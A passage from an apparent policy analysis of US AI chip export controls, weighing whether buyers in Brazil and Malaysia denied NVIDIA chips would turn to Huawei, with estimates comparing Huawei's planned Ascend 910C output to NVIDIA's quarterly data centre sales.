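Brazil could rent from an American cloud instead, but the provider could suspend its service. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court. A government may reasonably respond to this case by wanting hardware that a foreign company can't switch off.

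Owning American chips would give Brazil only some of the independence it wants. The chips would keep running if relations with the United States got worse, but Brazil would still depend on American companies for software updates, repairs and the next generation of chips. The preference for US companies therefore matters most to a government that needs computing power it can count on in an emergency, such as for its armed forces, and less to one that mainly wants cheap computing for its universities.

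### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

If foreign companies that can't get American chips buy Chinese ones, American chipmakers lose sales and Chinese chipmakers gain customers who build their software around Chinese chips. That could happen only if Chinese suppliers have chips to spare.

Buyers outside China could get very few Huawei AI chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. These figures are over a year old, and the second is only a plan, so Huawei's output could now be quite different.

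Huawei's planned output of 600,000 910C chips for the whole of 2026 would equal about 8 percent of the computing power NVIDIA sells in one quarter. A 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, so Huawei's output would equal about 480,000 H100s. Megaspeed's records imply a price of roughly $45,000 for each GB300, if each computing module was a full rack of 72. At that price, NVIDIA's data center revenue for one quarter would buy 2.4 million GB300s, equal to about 6 million H100s at 16-bit speed. Some of that revenue comes from networking equipment and older chips, but even if the estimate for NVIDIA is twice too high, Huawei's output for the year would be only about 16 percent of NVIDIA's for the quarter.

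If Huawei exported a tenth of its planned output, it could supply the equivalent of 48,000 H100s, enough to fill nine or ten orders like the ones in the Johor example. But it would have to turn away customers at home. Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled NVIDIA chips, which suggests that domestic chips are scarce, worse than NVIDIA's, or both. Still, the Chinese government might want Huawei to export chips to win influence abroad.

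Buyers also have reasons to hesitate before switching to Huawei's chips. Most AI software runs on NVIDIA's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes time. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A Malaysian neocloud that bought Ascend chips after failing to get a US license could lose any chance of getting one later.

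That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The episode shows both the demand for these chips and the pressure against buying them, though the order would have equaled only about 2,400 H100s.

The argument that export restrictions push buyers to Huawei is also weaker against a preference for American companies than against a ban. A customer in Malaysia whose local cloud can't get NVIDIA chips can rent the same chips from an American cloud in Johor. Most commercial customers would probably do that before rewriting their software for Huawei's chips. Governments that insist on owning their chips and companies that expect Washington to refuse them repeatedly are more likely to buy from China. Huawei can probably supply some of these buyers already,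 and it could supply many more if its production grows faster than Chinese demand.
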